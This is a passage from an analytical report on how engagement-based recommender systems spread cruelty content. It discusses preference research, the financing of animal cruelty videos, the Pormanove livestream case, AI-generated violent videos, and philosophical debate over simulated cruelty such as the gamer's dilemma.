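The audit has other limits. The re-ranked feed drew on only about twenty tweets per user, half of them already chosen for engagement, while Twitter could have chosen from a far larger pool. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They stated their preferences moments after reading each tweet, and might have answered differently on reflection.

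A newer audit suggests that some kinds of engagement are better evidence than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026). They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as caring or tradition, and compared these with the values users said they held. The values in posts from accounts that users followed correlated moderately with the users' own (0.30), but the values that the algorithm amplified from among those posts correlated negatively with them (−0.15).

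The researchers then compared the users' values with the posts they had acted on. Likes and reposts matched those values fairly well (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41, depending on the action and the user's party). Replies hardly matched at all (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply in order to argue. Yet Epstein and colleagues note that the ranking code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This part of the study used only 961 actions by 149 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. It also left out viewing time, which matters most for a clip of a beating, and watching takes even less thought than writing an angry reply.

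In another study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose which values their feeds should emphasise. The resulting order of posts had no correlation with their order in the feed ranked by engagement. This suggests that the posts people react to can be quite different from those that express what they care about, even when both come from the same accounts.

### The case for trusting behaviour

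Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. Milli and colleagues mention two reasons: stated preferences can fail to predict behaviour, and people may adjust their answers to what they think a researcher wants to hear. Both reasons apply especially to cruelty, because enjoying it is embarrassing.

The Canadian survey contains a hint of this. Only 1% of the teenagers who had seen violence or gore said it entertained them. But when the researchers asked for final thoughts, 33 comments described such material as normal, no big deal, or even funny and entertaining. One teenager wrote that "lots of kids" find it funny. Teenagers may notice this enjoyment in their classmates more readily than they admit to it themselves, particularly in a survey that reached them through their parents. The survey was anonymous, and parents agreed to let their children complete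 it alone, but some teenagers might not have trusted these assurances.

People also answer surveys as the person they would like to be. A man who says he wants documentaries but watches car chases every night may enjoy car chases and think he ought to enjoy documentaries. His viewing doesn't necessarily mean that an algorithm manipulated him. If a platform followed his stated preference, he would enjoy his evening less and might reasonably resent the platform.

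Another defence of viewing time is that people can value material they dislike. When asked what should be done about real violence online, 26 of the Canadian teenagers argued that people need to see it, for instance because it exposes police abuses or might make viewers more compassionate. A feed that removed everything its users disliked would remove most of the news from Gaza and Ukraine. Viewing time at least shows that people considered such footage worth their attention.

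These are good reasons not to treat surveys as the truth about what people want, but they are a weaker defence of the second premise. If the Twitter users had mainly been trying to look respectable, they should have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as on their own side, and they didn't. The point about information also counts against viewing time. Forty seconds of viewing doesn't show whether someone wanted to know what happened or wanted to see a person hurt, so it gives a recommender no basis for choosing between a news report and another video of a beating.

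Anyone who treats behaviour as evidence of what people want has to count all of it, including blocking an account, which takes more effort than watching. Among the Canadian teenagers who had seen violence or gore, 27% said they had unfollowed, blocked, removed or muted the account that shared it, and 3% said they had liked or upvoted it.

The effort an action takes is probably the best guide to how much it reveals about what a person wants. The students who counted letters in meaningless text to earn the right to blast an opponent with noise almost certainly wanted to do it. Someone who types in the address of a gore site every evening has also shown a preference, whatever he might say in a survey. A person who pauses over a clip that began playing by itself has shown much less. Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier for an algorithm to predict than considered choices because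 they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. If so, a recommender can learn to predict very accurately what will make people stop scrolling without getting any better at finding what they want.

### Why a longer visit can be worth less

Suppose someone really wants to see the clip of the beating. According to the third premise, showing it to her serves her, and perhaps it does the first time. But if she wants to know what happened in the car park, one clip may be enough, and the recommender responds to her forty seconds of viewing by showing her five other beatings.

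The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) weighed the balance of their whole feed rather than judging each post only by itself. A person can want one report of a killing but not twenty, even if each of the twenty would hold her attention.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user automatically moves on to another one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to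 stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long.

Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it is still interested.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
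- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time that one item takes.

If the reflective self stays interested with probability q after every item, it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. The impulsive self then keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) items. These bring the reflective self no value and cost it W each. This gives two formulas:

length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

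net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and the visit has length zero.

The table applies the formulas to two imaginary feeds, one of woodworking videos and one of street fights, using invented numbers. In both, an item the user still wants is worth 6, and the user's other options are worth 1 per item.

| | Woodworking | Street fights |
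|---|---|---|
| Chance that the reflective self is still interested (q) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Items the user wants | 10 | 2 |
| Further items the user watches | 1 | 9 |
| Length of visit | 11 | 11 |
| Value of the wanted items, minus W for each | 50 | 10 |
| Cost of the further items | −1 | −9 |
| Net value to the user | 49 | 1 |

Both feeds hold the user for eleven items, but the woodworking feed is worth forty-nine times as much to him. The company can't detect this difference from how long he stays or whether he returns. Both feeds leave him at least slightly better off than staying away, so his reflective self opens both again the next day.

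Now suppose the company makes the fight videos a little more gripping, so that p rises from 0.9 to about 0.91. The average visit grows from eleven items to twelve, which looks like an improvement, but the net value to the user has fallen to zero. If p rises any further, the user stops opening the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, visits are longest at exactly the point where the user gets nothing out of them. This would explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. Something similar may happen with violent material. Of the British teenagers who had seen weapons on social media, 52% told the Youth Endowment Fund that it made them less likely to use social media, though people who say this don't always cut back.

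Gripping material is not necessarily bad. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable to users as it becomes harder to stop consuming, as a well-made thriller might. For such content, longer visits go with happier users up to a point, but not beyond it. A sensible platform would therefore be more cautious about encouraging longer visits when its content is hard to stop consuming.

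The model assumes that the company wants only to please its users, so the problem would remain even if platforms stopped caring about advertising. But the model is theoretical and doesn't show how often real feeds resemble the one with street fights. Two of its other assumptions probably make such a feed look less harmful than it is. The first is that users can predict how much a visit will be worth, but a real user who always expects to stop after two clips may keep returning to a feed that leaves him worse off. The second is that an unwanted item only wastes the user's time, but an unwanted video of a killing can also keep him awake that night. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which is an ethical claim that this report will need to defend separately when it turns to long-term interests.

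A platform could tell the two feeds apart by asking the user, after some of his visits, whether he wishes he had stopped sooner. Platforms do ask similar questions. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies predict users' survey answers and use those predictions in ranking, and that this can make users more likely to stay. But survey answers are rare compared with clicks and therefore harder to predict, so engagement still determines most of the ranking.

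Some evidence also suggests that a feed can drop some of its most provocative material without making people enjoy it less. Northwestern University (2026) reported a field experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a feed with the newest posts first, and a feed that showed less from unusually prolific accounts, fewer toxic posts and more constructive ones. Over two months, the third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered, and toxic posts are much milder than footage of a beating.

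## Cruelty done to real people and animals for an audience

The comparison between the woodworking feed and the street-fight feed covered only what the user gained or lost. If somebody arranged the fights to film them, the harm to the men who got hurt also counts, and so does the harm to the men who will get hurt in the next fights. That harm counts even if the viewer would still want to watch after long reflection.

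### How watching pays for cruelty

People who post videos earn money from the attention they get, through advertising, donations or sales. If a video of someone tormenting a monkey earns enough, its maker has a reason to torment another monkey. The viewers and the recommender system that showed them the video are then part of the cause of what happens to the second monkey.

American law already treats live audiences this way. Attending a dogfight has been a federal crime since 2014, and supporters of that law argued that spectators' entrance fees and bets keep the fights going. Someone watching a video contributes much less. The Social Media Animal Cruelty Coalition (SMACC), a network of animal-protection organisations, estimated in its first report that cruelty videos on YouTube had earned about $15 million for their makers and $12 million for YouTube, according to Faunalytics' *Abused In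 Plain Sight*. That summary also mentions five billion views, probably the total for all the videos the coalition found. Dividing the makers' earnings by the views gives about a third of a cent per view. This figure is very rough, because the views include Facebook and TikTok and the earnings don't. But nobody tortures an animal for so little money, so it is hard to see how one viewer makes any difference.

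The philosopher Shelly Kagan answered a similar worry about buying chicken in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). His reasoning can also be applied to videos. Suppose a maker films another video for every $300 he earns, which takes about 100,000 views. Only one in 100,000 views triggers a new video, but a viewer can't tell which one it will be, so each view carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing another act of torture.

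Mark Budolfson objected in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019) that real supply chains have too much slack for this to work. Suppose the maker's videos usually get a million views and he will keep making them as long as they get at least 100,000. If one person stops watching, the chance that this makes him stop is far smaller than 1 in 100,000. Budolfson seems right about most individual viewers of popular videos.

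A recommender system can cut a video's audience enough to affect whether its maker films more cruelty. If 95% of his million views came from recommendations and the platform stops recommending his videos, he is left with 50,000 views and little reason to film another.

Individual viewers may still have a reason to stop. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they put every victim in agony. Parfit thought that each torturer acts wrongly, because each knows what the group is doing. The same reasoning could apply to people who knowingly watch torture videos, but not to someone whose phone started playing one automatically. A platform's case is simpler than the torturers', because a single company controls what the platform shows to all its viewers.

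A platform's control is incomplete, since someone who makes these videos can move to another platform. But few of the Canadian teenagers who had seen real violence had searched for it, so viewers like them are unlikely to follow him there. A greater worry is that someone who depends on small payments might film more videos if each one earns less. Ending the payments altogether would avoid this. Some people, however, hurt animals because they enjoy it, and would do so unpaid.

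### Counting animal cruelty videos

Most figures on animal cruelty videos come from SMACC and one of its members, Lady Freethinker. Both groups campaign for platforms to remove such videos, and Lady Freethinker sued YouTube over them in 2021. The table shows what they counted.

| Count | How they found the links | Links | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMACC's first report, 13 months | Investigators looked on YouTube, Facebook and TikTok | over 5,000 | probably about 5 billion |
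| SMACC, staged rescues, six weeks | Member groups documented them | 1,022 | 572 million for 605 of the links |
| SMACC, 2024 | Members of the public sent them in | 80,972 | – |
| SMACC, 2024, closer analysis | Probably collected by member groups | 2,050 | – |
| Lady Freethinker, May and June 2025 | Its investigators looked on five platforms | 2,341 | over 1 billion |

These counts can't show what share of all videos is cruel, because they all come from people who were looking for cruelty or reporting it. They also can't be added together, because the same video may appear in several.

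The 2024 figures on online animal cruelty vary with who collected the links. *Facebook hosts majority of online animal cruelty content* (Wainaina, 2025) reports that 87.5% of the 80,972 links from the public were on Facebook. But of the 2,050 links the coalition analysed more closely, only 1,133, or 55%, were on any platform owned by Meta. The two sets add up exactly to the 83,022 links in Born Free's *New data highlights scale of online animal cruelty*, so the smaller set probably came from the coalition's own members. The percentages may differ because the members of the public who report cruelty mostly use Facebook.

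The coalition also defines cruelty broadly, so its figure of 80,972 includes more than torture videos. Nearly a quarter of the reported Facebook content showed deliberate physical torture, but the most common kind on Instagram showed wild animals as performers or pets. Keeping a macaque in a dress may well be cruel, but the video isn't cruelty entertainment, because people watch it to see the animal dressed up rather than to see it suffer.

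The earnings estimate is probably less reliable than the view counts. YouTube's standard terms give makers 55% of a video's advertising income, and $15 million is almost exactly that share of the $27 million total, so the investigators probably multiplied views by a typical advertising rate without seeing anyone's accounts. If many of the videos carried no advertisements, their makers earned less than the estimate.

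The counts show that some of these videos reach very large audiences and that many stay up after people report them. Born Free says platforms had removed only about a third of the 2024 links by early 2025. But the argument from financing depends on makers stopping when their views fall, and none of the counts measured whether they do.

The link between payment and cruelty is clearer in private sales than in public videos. Lady Freethinker found that public videos led viewers to messaging apps such as Telegram, where people sell longer videos and paying customers request new ones. A customer who orders a video is responsible for the cruelty in it, even if the market is small.

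### Staged rescues

In a staged rescue, someone buries a puppy or lets another animal attack a kitten, then films themselves saving it. The 605 videos with view counts averaged about 945,000 views. According to Lady Freethinker, 21% of the staged-rescue content that SMACC documented included a request for money.

Staged rescue videos are also not cruelty entertainment, because the audience wants to see somebody being kind to an animal and would leave if an editor cut everything except the suffering. But real rescues are rare and nobody can schedule them, so a person who needs a new one every week has to put an animal in danger, and greater danger makes the rescue more moving. The animal is just as frightened as it would be if the audience enjoyed its suffering.

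The argument from financing therefore doesn't depend on anyone having a cruel desire. This also makes the problem harder to fix by learning more about what users want. Likes and survey answers are usually better evidence of that than viewing time, but here they would be just as misleading. Someone who likes a video of a staged rescue cares about animals and, if a researcher asked, would probably request more videos like it. Only their reflective preference would be different, meaning what they would want once they considered that the rescuer had put the kitten in danger.

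Most viewers have no way of knowing this. The coalition's warning signs are that no genuine animal organisation is involved, that nobody could plausibly have come across the scene by chance with a camera, and that the account keeps posting similar stories, sometimes with the same animal. Faunalytics adds that the attacking predator may behave like a pet. A viewer usually sees one video. The platform has more responsibility than the viewer because it has the whole account and can notice that the same kitten has been rescued four times.

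Platforms also help find the audience. They suggested about 22% of the links to the coalition's researchers, who had not searched for them. Ordinary users may get fewer of these suggestions, since a recommender would offer more staged rescues to people who had spent weeks watching them. Born Free warns that viewers who realize a rescue is staged can make matters worse by complaining in the comments. X's ranking formula, for example, gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like, even if the reply is angry.

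If platforms suppressed every video of an animal in distress, they would also suppress those that genuine rescuers use to raise money and campaigners use to expose abuse. SMACC asks platforms to distinguish cruelty content from legitimate animal-welfare footage.

### United States v. Stevens

American lawmakers have tried to stop animal cruelty by banning videos of it. A 1999 federal law made it a crime to create, sell or possess depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain. Congress was mainly concerned with "crush videos", which show people slowly crushing small animals to death, usually for viewers with a sexual interest in it. Sellers were easier to prosecute than the people in the videos, who rarely showed their faces, so prosecutors could seldom prove who they were or where they had filmed.

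Robert Stevens sold films of pit bulls fighting and attacking other animals. A court sentenced him to 37 months in prison, but in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) the Supreme Court struck down the law he was convicted under by eight votes to one. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the law was far too broad because it applied to any depiction of someone intentionally wounding or killing an animal if the act was illegal where the depiction was made, sold or possessed. Hunting is illegal in Washington, DC, so a shop there could have broken the law by selling a film of a lawful hunt in another state. The law made an exception for works of serious value, but the Court didn't think most hunting films would qualify. The government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but the Court refused to rely on that promise.

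The government also argued that courts should decide whether a type of speech deserves protection by weighing its value against its harm to society. Roberts called this "startling and dangerous". The Court had allowed bans on child pornography in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), partly because selling it gives people a reason to abuse more children. *Stevens* did not overturn this argument from financing, but it treated child pornography as a special case. It left open whether a law limited to crush videos would be constitutional.

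Justice Alito, the lone dissenter, thought the same reasoning applied to crush videos. He quoted a brief in which the Humane Society of the United States, another campaign group, said that the law's sponsors had declared the trade dead by 2007 and that the videos returned to the internet after an appeals court ruled against the law in 2008. This is some evidence that makers respond to the market, but not strong evidence, because some of the returning videos may have been old.

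Congress passed a narrower law within eight months. The Animal Crush Video Prohibition Act of 2010 bans making or distributing obscene videos in which someone intentionally crushes, burns, drowns, suffocates, impales or otherwise seriously injures a living mammal, bird, reptile or amphibian. It applies only to real acts and exempts hunting, slaughter for food and normal veterinary and farming practices. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2014. Prosecutors have since used it against Americans who paid people in Indonesia to torture monkeys on camera.

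The word "obscene" makes the law easier to defend in court, since the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity. But obscenity in American law concerns sex, so a dogfighting film like those Stevens sold would probably still be legal to sell, even though organising the fight is a crime. Britain's Online Safety Act instead places duties on platforms. Wainaina reports that the Act classes animal cruelty as "priority illegal content", and that platforms which fail to act can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their global revenue.

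### The death of Jean Pormanove

Raphaël Graven, a 46-year-old Frenchman known online as Jean Pormanove, died on the night of 17 August 2025 during a live broadcast that had lasted twelve days. *Dos 'influencers' se sientan en el banquillo en Francia por la muerte* (Turcan, 2026) describes him as one of the scapegoats of a group that staged violence and humiliation to get donations from its followers. The group broadcast on Kick, an Australian streaming platform with looser moderation than its larger rivals. The French news site Mediapart had already reported on the abuse in December 2024.

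In a ruling against Kick, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025) found that the channel was aimed at a young audience and encouraged them to pay for more violence and humiliation. A follower who pays for another humiliation and then watches it happen can't argue, as a buyer at the end of a long supply chain might, that the payment made no difference. The Parquet de Paris (2026), the city's prosecution service, says suspicious payments suggest that Kick and its managers also funded the channel directly, though no court has ruled on this.

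CP24's *French men get suspended jail sentences over livestreamed death* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Graven also netted about €265,000 from his streams between 2021 and 2025. The two streamers on trial, Owen Cenazandotti and Safine Hamadi, said the violence was scripted and partly staged and that Graven had agreed to all of it. Graven had told police before his death that he consented. GamesHub's *French Court Denies Nationwide Kick Ban After Streamer Jean Pormanove’s Death* reports that his mother defended the two men.

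A boxer also agrees to be hurt for money, so payment alone doesn't make consent worthless. But a referee can stop a boxing match, and it ends within the hour. Somebody whose income depends on the men hitting him may agree to things he would otherwise refuse. Even a scripted blow can hurt. Blocman (2026) notes in *Death of live streamer on kick.com* that the Paris court also found that the channel had not presented the scenes as fiction, and that a second victim, known as "Coudoux", appeared to be disabled and under guardianship. Even Hamadi's lawyer accepted after the verdict that part of the content "could not be consented to or scripted".

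The autopsy found that neither injuries nor another person's actions had caused Graven's death. Prosecutors pointed to his poor health and weak heart, and did not charge anyone with manslaughter. The case shows that an audience paid for violence that a court later found to be criminal, but not that it paid for a man's death.

On 5 August 2026 a court in Nice gave Cenazandotti a two-year suspended sentence and a €15,000 fine, and Hamadi an eighteen-month suspended sentence and a €5,000 fine. It also banned both from posting on social networks for six months. The prosecution had asked for a lifetime ban and for Cenazandotti to serve a year in prison, according to La Télé's *Procès Pormanove* (2026).

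News reports disagree about whether the court convicted the men of abusing a vulnerable person. Il Post's *Due persone sono state condannate per le violenze che portarono alla morte* (2026) says that it did. CP24, citing Hamadi's lawyer, says that the court acquitted them of this charge because Graven had told police he consented. The acquittal seems more likely, since MLex's *French court hands down convictions in Kick livestreamer’s death* (2026), which summarises the Nice prosecutor's statement, lists only aggravated violence and online incitement to hatred and violence.

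The case against Kick is less advanced. In January 2026 Paris prosecutors opened a judicial investigation into the company and its managers for suspected offences including failing to help a person in danger. They requested arrest warrants because the managers had not turned up for questioning. Kick had previously said it was cooperating, according to The Local's *French probe seeks warrants for tech execs over streamer’s death* (2026). The investigation was still open in August 2026.

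The French government had also asked the Paris court to block Kick for six months. The court refused in December 2025, partly because illegal content made up less than 1% of the platform's content, but it ordered Kick to keep the channel inaccessible in France. The 1% figure helps in judging whether blocking the rest of the platform would be fair, but it is a poor measure of harm, because a tiny share of the videos can attract a much larger share of the viewing and the money. Blocman adds that Kick had known about problems on the channel since at least December 2024, and that its procedures had not stopped such content from reappearing.

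### Recordings that nobody made for an audience

The argument from financing applies to a killer who films an attack because he wants viewers, except that they give him attention instead of money. When a gunman streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video within a day, most of them posted by people who were giving him the audience he wanted. The argument doesn't apply to footage of an accident, such as a fatal crash recorded by a traffic camera.

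With recordings of fatal accidents, the main concern is for the dead person and their family. In 2006 an eighteen-year-old Californian, Nikki Catsouras, died in a car crash, and highway patrol employees passed on photographs of her body. The pictures spread online, and strangers emailed them to her father. A state appeals court later allowed the family to sue.

Philosophers disagree about whether such pictures can also wrong the person who died. Epicurus held that nothing can be bad for people who no longer exist. Joel Feinberg replied in *Harm to Others* (1984) that some of our interests outlast us, which is why it seems wrong to break a promise to a dying friend even though she will never find out. If Feinberg is right, most people probably have an interest in strangers not laughing at their corpses. But the case for restraint can rest on the family's distress alone, which is real on either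 view.

Families sometimes want images of a killing to be seen. After two white men murdered fourteen-year-old Emmett Till in Mississippi in 1955, his mother, Mamie Till-Mobley, insisted on an open coffin so that people could see what the men had done to him. The photographs helped mobilise the civil rights movement. In 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident, but a video by a seventeen-year-old bystander, Darnella Frazier, showed an officer kneeling on his neck. A written account from Frazier would have been much easier to dismiss. Footage can matter even when the killers made it. In 2017 the International Criminal Court based an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander largely on videos of executions that had circulated on social media.

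Susan Sontag wrote in *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2003) that perhaps only people who can relieve extreme suffering, or learn from it, have a right to look at pictures of it, and that everyone else is a voyeur. This would exclude someone who watches the video of George Floyd's murder for a thrill. The test is harder to apply to other viewers, because most people can do nothing alone about police violence but can still vote or protest, and many who did so in 2020 had first watched the video. Viewers' reasons for watching also don't answer a family's objection, since a bereaved mother may not care whether strangers stare at her son's body out of solidarity or curiosity.

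Bearing witness requires that the record survive and that people can find it, but not that anyone set the footage to music or show it again to people who have already seen it. The Paris court made a similar distinction after Graven's death. It ordered Kick to remove footage of the violence against him whenever the company learned of it. But it refused to order the removal of every chat room with his name in the title, because that would have prohibited almost any mention of him on the platform.

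## Simulated and AI-generated cruelty

Every objection in the previous section depended on a real victim, such as a tormented kitten or a family grieving for its daughter. A generated video of a woman begging for her life has no such victim, and neither would a sequel. Philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades, mostly in video games. Platforms and AI developers now have to decide many more of these cases because of video generators.

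### Recent cases and what the companies did

A YouTube channel started in June 2025 posted only photorealistic videos of women being shot. According to 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot*, its 27 videos drew more than 175,000 views, and a watermark showed that the owner had made them with Veo, Google's video generator. Landymore adds in *YouTube Removes Disturbing AI Slop YouTube Channel Filled With Videos of Women* that the owner asked his nearly 1,200 subscribers to vote on the next victims, with ethnic groups among the options.

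The owner of this channel probably didn't run it for money. He complained that each of his Veo accounts cost about $300 a month, and that he was spending a lot "just to have fun". At a third of a cent per view, the rough figure for animal cruelty videos, all his views would have earned him less than $600. Cutting off his advertising income would therefore have made little difference, although he may still have wanted viewers.

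YouTube closed the channel after 404 Media asked about it. YouTube said the owner had broken its terms by starting a new channel after an earlier ban, so the closure doesn't show what it would have done about the same videos from a first-time uploader. A Google spokesperson said that Google's tools follow users' prompts and that the company works to enforce its policies. YouTube had earlier closed another channel, which had over 150 AI-made videos about invented murders. Tubefilter (2025) reports that the owner of that channel wanted to "overdose the viewer on luridness".

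In November 2025, 404 Media found accounts on TikTok and X posting clips of women and girls being strangled, made with OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. The same month, the campaign group Ekō opened teenage accounts on Sora 2. Its report *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content* (2025) says the accounts could generate school-shooting scenes, which OpenAI's policies prohibit. OpenAI announced the end of Sora in March 2026, apparently for commercial reasons rather than because of the violence. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that downloads had fallen 45% by January, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* says the company wanted to move resources to more profitable work.

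In autumn 2026, the technology news site Futurism investigated AI-generated videos of child abuse on Facebook. *Meta Is Allowing Horrifying AI-Generated Videos of Adults Beating Children* (Christian, 2026) described a huge number of accounts that uploaded generated videos of adults beating, burning and caging small children. Meta removed one account that Futurism had pointed out. A month later, *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Facebook Videos of Graphic Child Abuse* (Christian, 2026) reported that the account had come back and then disappeared again, and that Meta would not say why. Christian had sent Meta 19 more accounts, all of which were still up a day later. In November, Meta said that generated videos of coaches molesting young athletes broke no rule, then changed its mind when Futurism followed up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches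 Inappropriately Touching Young*).

Companies in these stories seem to act only when a journalist contacts them, partly because reporters rarely cover videos that moderators remove within the hour. But Meta left 19 accounts up after a journalist had listed them, so failing to find the videos can't have been its only problem.

Other AI-generated cruelty looks like a children's cartoon. In *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot*, an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, Pugnana (2026) describes TikTok videos in which cartoon carrots and potatoes torture and dismember one another. Some imitate footage from drug cartels or the Islamic State. Pugnana argues that the videos make viewers less sensitive to violence and could draw them towards extremism, but gives no counts and doesn't measure any effect on viewers. TikTok prohibits extreme violence, but the article doesn't report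 what the platform did about these videos.

Similar cartoons circulate on Facebook. In *Facebook AI Slop Has Grown So Dark That You May Not Be*, Tangermann quotes Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice-president, who said that the recommendation algorithm learns from what users watch and from signals that something is "not for you". Someone who watches a clip in horror and then scrolls on may never signal that it was unwanted.

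### Whether cruelty without a victim can be wrong

Immanuel Kant thought that we owe animals nothing for their own sake because they are not rational, but he still condemned cruelty to them. In his lectures he argued that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people, and in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that such cruelty dulls a sympathy we need in our dealings with one another. This argument extends easily to games and videos. Kant's critics usually reply that beating a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog. That objection does not apply to a drawing of a dog, so Kant's argument may work better for images than for animals.

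However, the argument holds only if cruelty to images carries over to living beings, and it might not. A player who shoots a drawing of a dog doesn't have to ignore an animal's pain, as someone who beats a real dog does. An actor can play a torturer every night for a year and remain gentle at home. Whether watching or playing at cruelty changes people is an empirical question, which the next section discusses.

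Some philosophers think that enjoying cruelty is bad whatever it leads to. If a dying man spent his last hour delighting in a generated film of a child's torture, many people would think something was wrong, even though he would not live to hurt a child himself. Tillson, in *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?*, defends the related view that committing a virtual murder in a game is wrong regardless of how it affects the player's character or behaviour.

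People can enjoy a cruel scene without having a cruel attitude. Readers of murder mysteries don't approve of murder, and people could watch a generated version of the car-park beating for many different reasons. The YouTube channel's polls are unusually informative about viewers' motives, because someone who votes on the ethnicity of the next woman to be shot is unlikely to be watching for the story. A person can also have a bad attitude without doing anything wrong. A man who is secretly pleased when a colleague fails has a fault, but he hasn't wronged the colleague.

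A different objection is that a video presenting the murder of women as fun may insult women in general, because men really do kill women. In The Independent's *Graphic AI videos of women being murdered seen by thousands of people*, the law professor Olga Jurasz says such videos help to maintain a culture in which women count as inferior. The philosopher Stephanie Patridge made a similar argument about games in 2011. She thinks that some images have an "incorrigible social meaning" because of how people have treated a real group, so a player can't cancel the insult by saying that it's only a game. Racist caricatures are the clearest example. This would explain why the shootings seem worse than the carrots. Her argument also applies to milder material based on real events, such as the generated scenes of immigration officers rounding up Latino workers described in 404 Media's *AI-Generated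 Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook*.

The objection may be that such videos make people despise women, which needs evidence that Jurasz's remarks did not include. It may instead be that the videos express contempt, but that depends largely on context, since a film that condemns violence against women might include a very similar shot. The objection also doesn't apply to a lot of other cruelty. A video of a middle-aged accountant being tortured doesn't demean any group that people actually attack, but it isn't obviously better than one with a different victim.

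The remaining view is that generated cruelty is permissible because it harms nobody. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. This is a strong argument against police searches of a horror writer's notebooks, but a weaker one about what companies should do. A model that declines to generate a torture scene doesn't punish anyone, and Mill's principle doesn't oblige a platform to find an audience for a video. A recommender may also show the video to people who never chose it, and it can upset them even if nobody in the scene was hurt.

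### The gamer's dilemma

The harmlessness argument has a consequence that most of its supporters dislike. Luck (2009), in *The gamer’s dilemma*, points out that virtual murder, in which a player makes a character murder another character, "scarcely raises an eyebrow". The usual defence is that nobody dies. But no child suffers in a virtual act of child abuse either, and most people think that playing such a game would be wrong. The dilemma consists of three claims that can't all be true:

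1. Virtual murder is permissible.
2. Virtual child abuse is not permissible.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between them.

The obvious response is to look for a difference between virtual killing and virtual child abuse. One possible difference is that children are especially vulnerable, but some popular games let players kill children too. Another proposal was that virtual child abuse is itself child pornography. Critics replied that child pornography is banned mainly because making it harms real children, which making a game doesn't do.

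Other philosophers deny that either act is always right or always wrong. Ali (2015), in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma*, argues that the morality of the act depends on how the game presents it. A killing that the story requires is different from one that a player commits for its own sake in an open world. Ramirez (2020), in *How to (dis)solve the Gamer's Dilemma*, emphasises how real the experience feels. One mission in *Grand Theft Auto V* (2013) has the player torture a man strapped to a chair, with controller movements that mimic the torturer's. Players and critics objected strongly, although the game is full of killing.

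Realism can't be the whole explanation. Later in the same mission, the player shoots a man who may well be innocent, in a scene about as realistic, and few people complained. Thomas Montefiore and Paul Formosa imagined a game with a murder mode and a child-abuse mode that become more lifelike at the same rate. They expect most players to stop playing the abuse mode first. In *Dark Patterns Meet the Gamer's Dilemma* (2025), they also warn that the debate about extreme content has drawn attention away from the ethics of how games work as systems.

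Tom Coghlan and Damian Cox think the difference is between death and suffering. As Montefiore and Luck summarise it in *The repugnant resolution*, a player who commits virtual child abuse ought to feel repugnance at himself, but one who commits virtual murder need not. On this view, nobody can imagine being dead, because it isn't like anything, but anyone can imagine pain and its aftermath. This would explain why players objected to the torture but not the shooting.

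If Coghlan and Cox are right, the popularity of shooting games does little to excuse cruelty entertainment. A player may kill two hundred soldiers in an evening without dwelling on any of them, whereas the YouTube channel showed each woman pleading first. Their argument is weakest where it moves from disgust to wrongness. Disgust is a fitting response to a documentary about parasites, but watching one isn't wrong. Coghlan and Cox mean moral disgust at oneself, but we may need to know that playing the game is wrong before we can know that this disgust is fitting. Coghlan (2025) has since asked when and why playing alone threatens a player's moral identity.

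In a later paper (2022), Luck proposed that some wrongs are too grave to treat lightly. Television audiences enjoy cosy series about village murders but would be appalled by one about village child molesters. The proposal fits the Facebook videos, which turn child abuse into something to scroll past, but it doesn't explain why murder isn't also too grave to treat lightly.

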